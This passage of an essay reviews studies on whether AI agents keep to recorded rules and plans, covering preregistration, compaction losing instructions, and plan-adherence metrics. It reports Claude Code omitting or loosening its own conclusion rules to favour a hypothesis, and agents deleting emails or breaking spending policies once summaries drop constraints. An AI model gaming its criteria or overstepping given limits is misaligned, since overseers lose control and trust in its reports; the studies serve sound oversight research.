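The stricter process of registered reports doesn't seem to make research less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and overall quality, and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

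A company could copy the journal's promise as well as its review. If the manager in the refund case counted a large refund as finished work once the agent had held and reported it, the agent could complete the task without breaking the rule. No study of registered reports tests whether an agent would respond to that change.

### Whether a plan can allow changes

Supporters of preregistration often call it "a plan, not a prison", meaning that researchers should be able to deviate from the plan for good reasons if they disclose the change. Rubin argues that this flexibility defeats one of the main purposes of preregistration.

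This purpose comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that a hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. A test with a 5 percent false positive rate can therefore support a claim with a severity of at least 95 percent. Rubin accepts that a fixed and detailed plan helps readers judge severity. For example, if a researcher registers three tests and reports only the one that was significant, a reader of the plan can calculate that the real false positive rate was 1 − (1 − 0.05)³, or 14 percent.

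The difficulty comes when the researcher may change the plan. Suppose a researcher registers Student's t-test, which compares two groups and assumes that both vary by about the same amount. The data break that assumption, so the researcher switches to Welch's t-test, which does not need it. The change is sensible and is not an attempt to get a better result. But a false positive rate describes what would happen if the researcher repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh samples. Some samples would lead to Student's test and others to Welch's, so the procedure now contains two tests.

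Other samples would prompt other sensible changes to the plan. Nobody can list all of these changes in advance, so nobody knows how many tests the procedure contains, which they would need to know to calculate its error rate. Rubin concludes that this is true even when the researcher follows the plan exactly, because the researcher would have deviated if the data had been different. Forbidding all changes doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher would sometimes have to use a test that doesn't suit the data.

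Daniël Lakens, who defends preregistration on Mayo's terms, replies that other scientists can judge a deviation once they can see it. They can ask which other analyses were defensible and whether they would have led to the same conclusion. Rubin answers that this does not restore the error rate, because each new sample could still call for a new test.

In a more technical reply, Sarfati and Vilfort ask the researcher to state which results would have prompted the extra analysis, and show how to calculate a valid confidence interval given that condition. If the reason for the extra analysis had nothing to do with the data, such as the arrival of a new statistical method, no correction is necessary. If the researcher reports an estimate only because it was significant, the correction can be large when the estimate is close to the significance cut-off. This answers part of Rubin's objection,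 but only if the researcher can describe the reason accurately and is honest about it.

Rubin seems right that an adjustable plan cannot guarantee a particular error rate, but the practical damage may often be small. The formula for the combined error rate of many tests assumes that the tests are independent, while Student's and Welch's tests usually agree on the same data. A visible deviation also gives readers information that an error rate cannot. If a study registered savings as its outcome but reports deposits, the reader can ask why and look for the savings result. In a 2023 survey that Sarfati and Vilfort cite, 83 percent of experimental economists supported deviations if the authors disclosed them.

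The same trade-off applies to rules for agents. If an agent may pay an unapproved refund whenever it considers a case exceptional, the finance director cannot predict how many it will pay. If it has to log each exception, she can at least review them afterwards. If it may never make an exception, it will sometimes apply the rule where it makes no sense. Rubin warns that people may similarly cling to a poor method because they have registered it. The coding agent in the previous section made much the same mistake when it built an extra layer of software to satisfy an outdated ADR.

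### AI agents as analysts

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents keep to their own analysis plans and whether a prompt can bias their conclusions. The agents were given a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data, which was whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy. The human teams had reached very different estimates. The share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions, so human researchers do not always draw conclusions that match their results.

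The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each did the task 20 times without human help or memory of earlier runs. In every run, the agent wrote a plan, wrote and ran the analysis, and then wrote a conclusion.

Alizadeh and colleagues estimated how many statistical models each plan implied by multiplying the number of outcomes by the number of ways of measuring immigration. Claude Code planned about 20 models per run on average but ran about 53, and it exceeded its plan every time. Codex's averages were close, at about 19 planned and 18 run, but individual runs ranged from 2 models to 58. Human teams planned about 10 and ran 1.8 times as many.

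Some of Claude Code's extra models were part of its plans. The plans often listed further checks, such as repeating the analysis with one country left out at a time, but the estimate of planned models did not include them. The Codex result is a better warning about measurement, because it shows that an average can match the plan almost perfectly when many individual runs do not.

Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the experiment with two altered versions of the prompt. In one, they told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. In the other, the confirmatory version, they told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows in how many runs the agent concluded in favour of the hypothesis.

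| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction to select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief had little effect, and the small increases could be due to chance. The instruction to select supporting results moved Claude Code from 10 to 90 percent. Yet its estimates barely changed. The share that were significantly negative, and so supported the hypothesis, rose from 18.7 to 26.0 percent, which is within the margin of error. A reviewer who looked only at the estimates would have concluded that the prompt did almost nothing.

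The change was in how Claude Code went from the numbers to a conclusion. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule for this step, such as declaring support if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, only 8 plans did. The number of plans with a strict rule, which required a minimum number of significant estimates, fell from 6 to 2, and the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2.

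Alizadeh and colleagues describe this as rule omission rather than rule softening. Claude Code mostly left the rule out instead of writing one and then weakening it, so nothing in the plan contradicted a favourable conclusion. Of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule, at least 10 ended in support, compared with 2 of 9 under the neutral prompt.

They found only three runs in which Claude Code actively softened its criteria. In one, it adopted a new rule after seeing the results and declared the hypothesis supported because 16 of 18 effects pointed in the expected direction. In another, it acknowledged that the conclusion depended on which summary it used, then chose a looser one over the test that its own main analysis required. In the third, it relaxed the threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10.

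Leaving out the rule can't be the whole explanation, however. The number of plans with a rule fell only from 11 to 8, which could be chance. When the prompt asked for a particular answer, 18 runs ended in support and only 12 had no rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must also have ended in support. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. A written rule therefore seems to have offered little protection once the prompt asked for a particular answer. Some of those 8 rules were probably easier to satisfy, and Claude Code seems to have disregarded others.

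The experiment is a limited test of pre-commitment. It covers one research question and two agents, and Codex hardly responded to the instruction. As Alizadeh and colleagues point out, the result isn't evidence of deception, because Claude Code did what the prompt asked. The most important limit is that the agent wrote its plan after reading the instruction to favour the hypothesis, and a plan written under pressure is a poor safeguard against the same pressure. The equivalent in the refund case would be letting the agent draft the approval rule after the manager has told it to empty the queue. In a fairer test, a person would set the rule for drawing a conclusion before giving the agent the confirmatory prompt.

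Even so, a reviewer who checked only that the experiment's agents ran the planned analyses would have missed the problem almost completely. Reviewers also need to check that the plan includes a rule for reaching the conclusion and that the agent applied it.

### When the experiment costs pennies to repeat

Preregistration works partly because data are expensive. A psychologist who dislikes a result has to recruit more people to try again. Vaccaro points out that this obstacle disappears when the subject is an AI agent, since another run takes seconds and costs pennies. Researchers can also vary the wording of the prompt, the model, its settings and how they score its answers, usually without leaving a trace in the published paper.

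To show how much this matters, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, results ranged from strong anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present the finding as robust.

Vaccaro proposes a registration template that records the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings and the rules for discarding answers. Researchers also report how many prompts and models they tried before registering. Readers should know if someone tested fifteen prompts and registered the one that gave the expected result. But the template depends on honest disclosure, and Vaccaro does not test whether it reduces false findings.

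Thomas and colleagues propose a way to make searching for a favorable result before registration less useful. Preregistration protects against p-hacking only if the data do not exist when the researcher commits to the plan, but a researcher can query a released language model before registering. Under their proposal, the researcher develops the method on current models, registers it with precise criteria for eligible future models, and then runs the final analysis on the first eligible model released after registration.

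Thomas and colleagues tested this with two tasks in which there was nothing to find. In one, a language model judged whether 100 scientific reviews were AI-generated, although all dated from 2020, before such models were widely available. In the other, it compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Across the full set of diaries, the second day had fewer calories about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-generated, or to choose the second day at least 53 percent of the time.

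In the review task, 17 of the 23 hacks that worked on one model failed on the next, a mitigation rate of 73.9 percent. In the food task, 32 of 44 failed, or 72.7 percent. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. When Thomas and colleagues simulated a researcher who chose the most promising hack to register, the mitigation rate was still at least 60 percent.

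The threshold in the food task is low enough that luck explains many of the hacks. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day at least 53 times out of 100 in about 31 percent of attempts. In the published results, roughly 24 percent of all usable combinations crossed the threshold, and 27 percent of those that crossed it on one model did so again on the next. A successful hack was therefore hardly more likely to work on the next model than any other combination. In the review task, the figures were about 12 and 26 percent, so hacks carried over more. Blocking lucky results is still worthwhile, because p-hacking often consists of collecting them. But the rates are weaker evidence about a prompt that reliably pushes models toward a false answer.

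The protocol seems to cause few missed discoveries. When Thomas and colleagues put real differences into the food data, the next model confirmed them about as often as a second run of the same model did. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited only 14.5 days on average for an eligible model. Since release dates are public, a reader can check whether the researcher used the first eligible model.

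## How the record reaches the agent and stays in its memory

A researcher who forgets a registered plan can look it up, but an agent may have no indication that a decision exists if the record is outside its context window. ADR 14, the refund rule, can therefore affect a payment only if its text enters the window and stays there until the agent pays.

### Five routes into the context window

The company can put the rule in the system message, which is text that whoever runs the agent sets before the conversation begins, or in a rules file that the harness loads at the start. A manager can also type the rule as a message. The company can also leave the rule in a document for the agent to open, or in stored memory, the notes that an agent keeps between sessions.

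Some of these routes can fail before the work starts. By default, Claude Code reads a project's AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. According to Anthropic, a personal CLAUDE.local.md file counts too, so an employee who adds one for private notes stops the agent from reading the team's AGENTS.md in her sessions. Codex combines AGENTS.md files from the top of the project down to the working folder, and stops adding them when the total reaches 32 KiB, the default limit given in OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. Because the most specific files come last, a long general file can use up the limit before Codex reaches the payment team's own rules.

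A document helps only if the agent decides to open it, and in one experiment agents opened policy files in 3.5 percent of runs. Stored memory is a poor place to keep a ratified decision, because in Claude Code the agent itself chooses what to save and how to word it. The harness also loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index, whichever comes first.

Claude Code can log which rules files it loaded and when. The finance director can use this log to confirm that the rule was loaded, but not that it was still in the context window six hours later.

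### What the harness keeps when the window fills

When a long session fills the window, the harness makes room by context compaction. Most harnesses ask a model to summarise the work so far, discard the conversation and continue from the summary. Others simply cut the oldest messages. What happens to a rule depends on how it arrived:

| Route | What usually happens to the rule |
|---|---|
| System message | The harness keeps it word for word. |
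| Main rules file | Claude Code reads it again from disk and puts it back. |
| Rules file for one folder or file type | Claude Code summarises it with the conversation and reloads it when the agent next touches a matching file. |
| User message | Many harnesses summarise or delete it once it is old. |
| Document the agent opened | The harness summarises it, although Claude Code re-reads up to five recently changed files. |
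| Stored memory | The harness may reload the index, but it summarises notes that the agent opened later. |

Anthropic advises moving any rule that must survive compaction from folder-specific files into the main one. In the refund case, an agent could pay through a payment tool without touching any file in the payments folder, so a rule kept there would not be reloaded after compaction.

Harnesses differ most in how they treat user messages when they compact a conversation. Microsoft's *Compaction* describes an agent framework in which every strategy keeps system messages, but several delete or summarise old user messages. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, keeps both system messages and the original input, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. In OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, a rule in the first message stays in context only if the summary includes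 it.

### What summaries leave out

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* by running frontier models on long tasks in OpenCode. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild an existing program and were not allowed to copy it, use the internet or wrap the original. These three rules appeared only in the first message. On average, the first compaction summary left out about one of them, and about two were missing by the tenth.

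Of the models that compacted regularly, the two with the largest context windows showed no measurable difference in task scores when they compacted more often. The agents could recover their progress by re-reading their own files, but the rules were not in any file. A company that judges its harness by finished tasks would therefore not notice that the rules had been lost. A refund limit is an instruction about how to work. In records of real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

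The size of the loss varies widely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, planted user constraints in long histories and found that only 17 percent survived on average. Small open-weight models wrote most of the summaries. GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, kept between 6.7 and 98 percent, depending on the setting. In one set of agent sessions, about 90 percent of constraints survived when the history was 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and fewer survived as it grew toward 100,000.

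Repeated summaries make the loss worse. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) applied Claude Code's summary prompt to 20 real agent configurations, using Sonnet 4.6. The share of safety rules preserved fell from 53 percent after one round to 10 percent after five. Claude Code reloads its main rules file separately, so in practice this loss threatens rules that reach the agent in other ways.

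### *Governance Decay*

A missing rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it, and *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often that happens. Each session began with a policy stated in the conversation, continued with ordinary work and ended with a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the policy. A program then checked the agent's tool call for signs of a violation, such as an email address outside the company.

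Chen ran nine such tasks three times each on seven models under seven conditions, which makes 1,323 episodes. Four of the conditions matter here, with 189 episodes in each:

| Condition | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| No policy at all | 47 percent |
| Policy in view | 0 percent |
| Policy stated, then compaction | 30 percent |
| Policy put back after compaction | 0 percent |

Any test of a written rule needs the comparison in the first two rows, and the visible policy passed it completely. Compaction then undid almost two-thirds of the improvement on average, but the models differed widely. After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the policy in 59 percent of episodes, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4 percent and GLM-5.1 in none.

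Chen also had a separate model judge whether each summary still contained the policy. Agents never broke the policy in the 90 episodes where the judge found it in the summary, but they broke it in 38 percent of the 315 episodes where the judge found it missing. These figures cover five of the models and include sessions with text that Chen had planted to disturb the summary. A recheck of 81 episodes by three judge models gave almost the same rates, 0 and 40 percent.

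Five of the tasks used rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending cap of 100 dollars or a requirement to write emails in English. The other four used safety norms that models often follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the organisation's rules and by 6 points for the safety norms. A model's training gives it some reason to protect a social security number even if nobody mentions it, but the model can't learn this company's refund limit from training. The spending cap is the task most like the refund rule, and its violations rose by 43 points.

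In a smaller test with three models, Chen delivered the organisation-specific policies by different routes before compaction. Violations did not rise when the policy was in the system message. Violations rose by 50 points when the policy was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool's output.

### Deletion or mere length

Models can also lose track of material in a long text, so Chen tested on GLM-5.1 whether the agents might have forgotten the policy even without a summary. The model never broke the policy when it had the whole conversation, about 5,900 tokens. It broke the policy 60 percent of the time when it had a summary that omitted the policy, and never when Chen put the policy back into the same summary.

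Since the two summaries differed only in whether they included the policy, its absence must have caused the violations. The test is less informative about the effect of context length. Some models now have context windows of a million tokens, and a rule that holds at 5,900 tokens may weaken at 500,000.

Chen then had three models continue from one another's summaries, with 15 episodes for each pairing. Agents working from GLM's summaries broke the policy in 7 to 13 percent of episodes. GLM broke it in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's, so its clean record in the main experiment came from writing good summaries. The agent also matters, because with DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the policy in 93 percent of episodes and Claude in 33 percent. Chen therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the summariser causes the failure and the agent does not.

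The 30 percent figure also depends on very short summaries. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the policy rose from 23 to 88 percent and violations fell from 28 to 7 percent. A harness that allows longer summaries should therefore do better than the headline result, at least after the first compaction. Repeated compaction is a further risk, since violations rose to 78 percent over four rounds.

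### Putting the rule back

Chen proposes that the harness store the rule outside the conversation and insert it again, word for word, after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations to zero in all seven models. It also did not make the agents too cautious. They completed 99 percent of permitted requests, such as a purchase below the cap, compared with 90 percent when the policy was simply in the original conversation.

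Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. It deleted none before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary omitted the instruction to wait.

Restating the constraint in the next message reduced the number to 13. It may not have fallen to zero because a summary can also change the task. In one session the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, and a reminder to wait for approval does not correct that description. Another possible reason is that the agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an older open-weight model that may follow instructions less reliably than most of the models Chen tested.

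Wang and colleagues built a separate tool that extracts constraints found only in a conversation and attaches them to each summary. It preserved more than 90 percent of these constraints. A company with a ratified record doesn't need to extract anything, because the harness can reload the exact words from a file.

### Rules that fade while still in view

An agent can also fail to follow a rule that is still in its context window. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which most of the rules files told the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". Following this instruction takes no judgement and hardly interferes with the work. Agents that were given it wrote the comment in roughly two-thirds of functions in the main set of sessions, while agents without it never wrote the comment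 in 1,669 functions.

McMillan varied four things about the files that developers often worry about:

| What changed | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length, from 25 to 500 lines | 60 to 68 percent |
| Position of the instruction, from top to bottom | 62 to 68 percent |
| One file, two files or four | 62 to 68 percent |
| A contradictory instruction in another file | 64 percent with or without it |

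None of these differences was statistically significant. There is fairly strong evidence that length and contradiction make no difference within the ranges tested, but position and the number of files could still have effects of up to about six points.

Compliance did fall as sessions went on. With each additional function, the odds that an agent would include the comment fell by 5.6 percent on average. At that rate, an agent that complied 70 percent of the time would comply about 57 percent of the time ten functions later. But many agents first left out the comment within four functions and later resumed adding it, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, so it needs a new test. The task made a larger difference. Compliance was 45 percent when agents reworked an existing sidebar and 71 percent when they built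 a new dashboard.

These results look much worse than Chen's zero violations with the policy in view, probably because the tests were different. Chen's agents met one request that plainly triggered the rule, while McMillan's had to remember to do a small chore many times during other work. A refund agent that processes forty requests, four of which trigger a rule, falls somewhere in between. It might give a payment rule more weight than a rule about comments, but a payment rule is also harder to apply. Some harnesses repeat the agent's plan at intervals to counter this fading.

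### What rules files do to success and cost

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of loading a rules file in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They gave four coding agents 438 programming tasks, with and without such files. For 138 of the tasks, the project's developers had committed their own file, and the rest had only model-generated files.

Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and 2 points on the other, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. Generated files raised the cost of running the agent by 20 to 23 percent, and developers' files raised it by up to 19 percent.

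The files did change how the agents worked. When a file mentioned the package tool uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out general overviews of the code, which did not help agents find the relevant files sooner, and including only requirements that the agent could not learn elsewhere. Success rates are weak evidence of whether a file works for oversight. ADR 14, for example, was not written to help the agent clear the queue, and an agent that obeys it will sometimes finish less work.

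### Load every record, or let the agent look

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared the two options by running Claude Code and Codex on real programming tasks with no rules file, with the whole file always loaded, or with a set of topic files that they could open when needed. Over 288 runs, Claude Code succeeded 53 percent of the time with no rules file and 56 percent with either alternative. Codex succeeded 59 percent of the time with no rules file, 57 percent with the whole file loaded and 53 percent with the topic files. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 points. The topic files also contained far more text than the rules file in two of the three projects.

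In one project, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the suite 3.7 times per run without the warning, 2.4 times with the file always loaded and 1.7 times with the topic file. An agent can therefore follow advice that it looks up, at least when the prompt includes where to look, as Khatri's did. But this evidence comes from a handful of tasks, and a slow test suite is itself a reason to heed the advice.

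The objections to loading the whole record are weaker than the objections to relying on the agent to look rules up. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file and says longer files reduce adherence, but McMillan found no such effect up to 500 lines. Chen found no violations when the harness re-inserted the relevant rule among 15 unrelated ones. Loading everything costs more, but a company that cannot reverse a mistaken payment may accept that. If the agent has to look rules up, it has no reason to search for one it has forgotten, and it may give a rule it finds in a document less weight than one from the user.

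A company can avoid much of the choice by splitting each record. About twenty records as long as ADR 14 would fill Codex's default limit of 32 KiB, but more than a hundred would fit if only their Decision paragraphs were loaded. The harness could load those paragraphs at the start and after every compaction, and leave the context, rejected options and consequences in files for the agent to open. Exceptions are harder to place, because an agent that sees only the decision can miss them. It will hold a large refund when the approver is away, which is safe, but it won't know that the deputy could sign.

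## How closely agents follow a plan they were given or declared

Three studies from 2026 measured how closely agents follow a plan or procedure that is in their context window. They covered plans that people gave to agents, plans that agents wrote themselves, and procedures that agents had agreed to follow.

### Scoring a run against its plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested agents that fix bugs in real software projects. The agents ran in SWE-agent, a harness whose default prompt includes a plan with four phases:

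1. Navigate: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduce: write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: change the code to fix the bug.
4. Validate: run that test again and write new ones to check the fix.

A program assigned each action in a trajectory to a phase. It counted work on a new test as reproduction if the agent had not yet changed the code, and as validation if it had. It treated running the project's existing tests as outside the plan. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's.

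Liu and colleagues then calculated three numbers for each trajectory:

- Phase coverage is the share of the planned phases that appear at least once.
- Order is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the trajectory combined. It drops below 1 only if the agent does something outside the plan.

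The overall score is their geometric mean:

compliance = ∛(coverage × order × fidelity)

| What the agent did | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate, patch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Reproduce, navigate, patch, validate | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| All four phases in order, plus the existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

The first row contains two of the four phases, both in the planned order. In the second row, reproduction comes too early, so only navigation, patching and validation count.

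Skipping a phase lowers the agent's score twice, once for coverage and once for order. Running the existing tests, which is usually good practice, lowers the score almost as much as doing a phase out of order. An agent also gets full credit for reproduction if it writes a single useless test.

Other researchers use a language model to score adherence. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a model the whole trajectory and told it to treat any omitted step as a failure of adherence, even if the omission didn't affect the result. Liu and colleagues consider this method costly and potentially unstable.

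### Four models and the standard plan

Liu and colleagues tested four models on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests that check each fix, and 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Each model attempted each task ten times, three times with the standard plan and once with each of seven variations, which produced 21,120 trajectories. All four models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

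Devstral-small, a small coding model, was the most consistent at following the four phases in order, but it also did a lot that the plan didn't mention. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan (fidelity of 0.99), but it often skipped phases or did them out of order. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction phase, though less often on hard bugs. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance.

These scores don't show how much the plan influenced the agents, because an agent might work the same way without it. Liu and colleagues therefore removed the plan and left only the instruction to fix the issue. Most of Devstral-small's trajectories still went through navigation, reproduction, patching and validation in that order. GPT-5 mini again followed much the same order, though it often skipped reproduction. The DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched. Much of Devstral-small's high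 compliance therefore reflected how it works without a plan. The plan changed the DeepSeek models' behaviour more, even though they followed it less closely.

On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13 percent lower on average across all the plan settings. The DeepSeek models in particular kept returning to navigation and patching and never reached validation. But the sample has only 31 tasks. Liu and colleagues started with 266 and kept those that at least one model had solved with the standard plan, which could make that plan look better than the variations.

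### Removing, adding and reordering phases

A plan that matches an agent's habits is a weak test of whether it follows plans, so the changed plans are more informative. The table gives average compliance with four of them, for runs that solved the task and for runs that did not.

| Model | Reproduction removed | Existing tests added | Patch before reproduction | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
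| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.42 |
| Devstral-small | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

When the plan left out reproduction, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still did it sometimes, but less consistently than with no plan, and they solved notably fewer tasks than with the standard plan. The agents seem to have taken the omission partly as an instruction to skip the step. This is a risk for anyone who approves plans. If a refund plan lists "look up the order, pay, record the payment" but omits a check for earlier refunds on the same order, an agent that would have checked unprompted may no longer do so.

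GPT-5 mini did much worse when the validation phase was removed, apparently because it relies on that phase to catch bad patches. DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse, since it often skipped validation anyway.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad, incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. Their results support this for GPT-5 mini when the plan omitted validation and for Devstral-small when it omitted reproduction. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is hard to interpret because many of its failures had little to do with the quality of the plan. In 349 tasks without the reproduction phase, it wrote its tool calls as plain text, which SWE-agent could not execute, and the runs ended in repeated errors. The same thing happened in 413 tasks when the only change was to ask for a summary at the end.

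Adding a useful phase didn't reliably help either. One variation added an instruction to run the project's existing tests at the start and the end. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which already ran those tests, solved about as many tasks as before, while DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long test output led it to set up the test environment instead of finding the bug. The request for a summary made little difference to any model except DeepSeek-R1.

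The reordered plan required agents to patch the code before writing the reproduction test. Devstral-small still mostly reproduced the bug first. Its average order score on solved tasks was 0.75, the score for doing all four phases in the old order. DeepSeek-V3 often followed the new plan and went straight from navigation to patching. It solved 196 tasks instead of 191, but the difference disappeared when Liu and colleagues excluded tasks with unstable results. Agents that followed the new plan may have received no credit for the reproduction phase, because the study's general rule counts a new test written after the patch as validation.

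### Reminders every five steps

In the last variation, Liu and colleagues put the standard plan back into the agent's context every five steps. All four models solved more tasks. Compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the reminders stopped agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated folders. Their compliance score would leave out much of that benefit because exploring an unrelated folder still counts as navigation. The result fits McMillan's finding that Claude Code followed a small instruction less often as a session went on. Reminders take few resources, and a harness can add them without anyone watching the run.

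### Whether following the plan causes success

For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, compliance was significantly higher in runs that solved the task. It was also higher in those runs for DeepSeek-V3, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, compliance was lower in runs that solved the task, but not significantly.

Compliance could correlate with success even if it had no effect on the outcome. On an easy bug, the agent soon finds a fix and has time to validate it, while on a hard one it may still be patching when the run ends. DeepSeek-R1 is an extreme case, since a run that breaks down after a few malformed tool calls both fails the task and misses most of the plan. Difficulty can also hide a benefit of compliance. GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on hard bugs, which it was more likely to fail, so its failed runs show slightly higher compliance than its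 successful ones.

Removing the plan is a better test because it compares the same models on the same tasks with and without it. All four solved fewer tasks without the plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small and larger for the DeepSeek models, even though the DeepSeek models had followed the plan less closely. Having the plan in the prompt evidently helped agents that only partly followed it. The reminders also improved success in three models without making them follow the plan more closely. Together, these results are good evidence that a sensible plan helps, but much weaker evidence that following it strictly does.

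The plan sometimes made the agent do worse. Each model solved 11 to 34 tasks only when it had no plan, or 4 to 16 after Liu and colleagues allowed for chance. In the cases they inspected, the agent with a plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to pass it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have remembered some of these fixes from its training data.

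Chance affects these results because agents vary so much from run to run. Over three runs with the same standard plan, GPT-5 mini solved 96 of the 497 tasks in some runs but not others, and DeepSeek-R1 did so on 210. A task counts as solved if the patch passes the tests, but a passing patch may not be good enough to merge. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written patches and would have rejected many that passed.

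### Plans that agents declare themselves

Coding tools often have the agent write a plan for a person to approve before the work starts. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow plans they wrote themselves. Nobody approved these plans, so the study measures only what happens after the agent writes one.

The experiments used three models and four benchmarks: household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and coding tasks (SWE-bench Verified). In the main test, the model wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in its context. A program checked whether the trajectory contained every checkable step of the plan in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed this check, as a range across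 the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 |

Agents kept to their plans in a minority of runs on every benchmark except WebArena. The abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for the other three benchmarks, but Gemma-4-26B kept to its plans in only 12.1 percent of runs on SWE-bench. Oota and colleagues attribute the better WebArena results to short plans, which they say average fewer than four steps. But in their table the WebArena plans average 5.1 to 6.7 steps, about as long as the others, so the difference probably has another cause.

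The rate falls steeply with plan length partly because one missing step fails the whole run. An agent that carries out each step as planned 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, will complete a five-step plan in 33 percent of runs (0.8⁵) and a nine-step plan in 13 percent (0.8⁹). The Mind2Web results are close to this pattern, so agents there may follow each step of a long plan as reliably as each step of a short one. On ALFWorld the fall is too steep for this explanation alone. Longer plans may also belong to harder tasks, and agents had at most 24 actions to finish.

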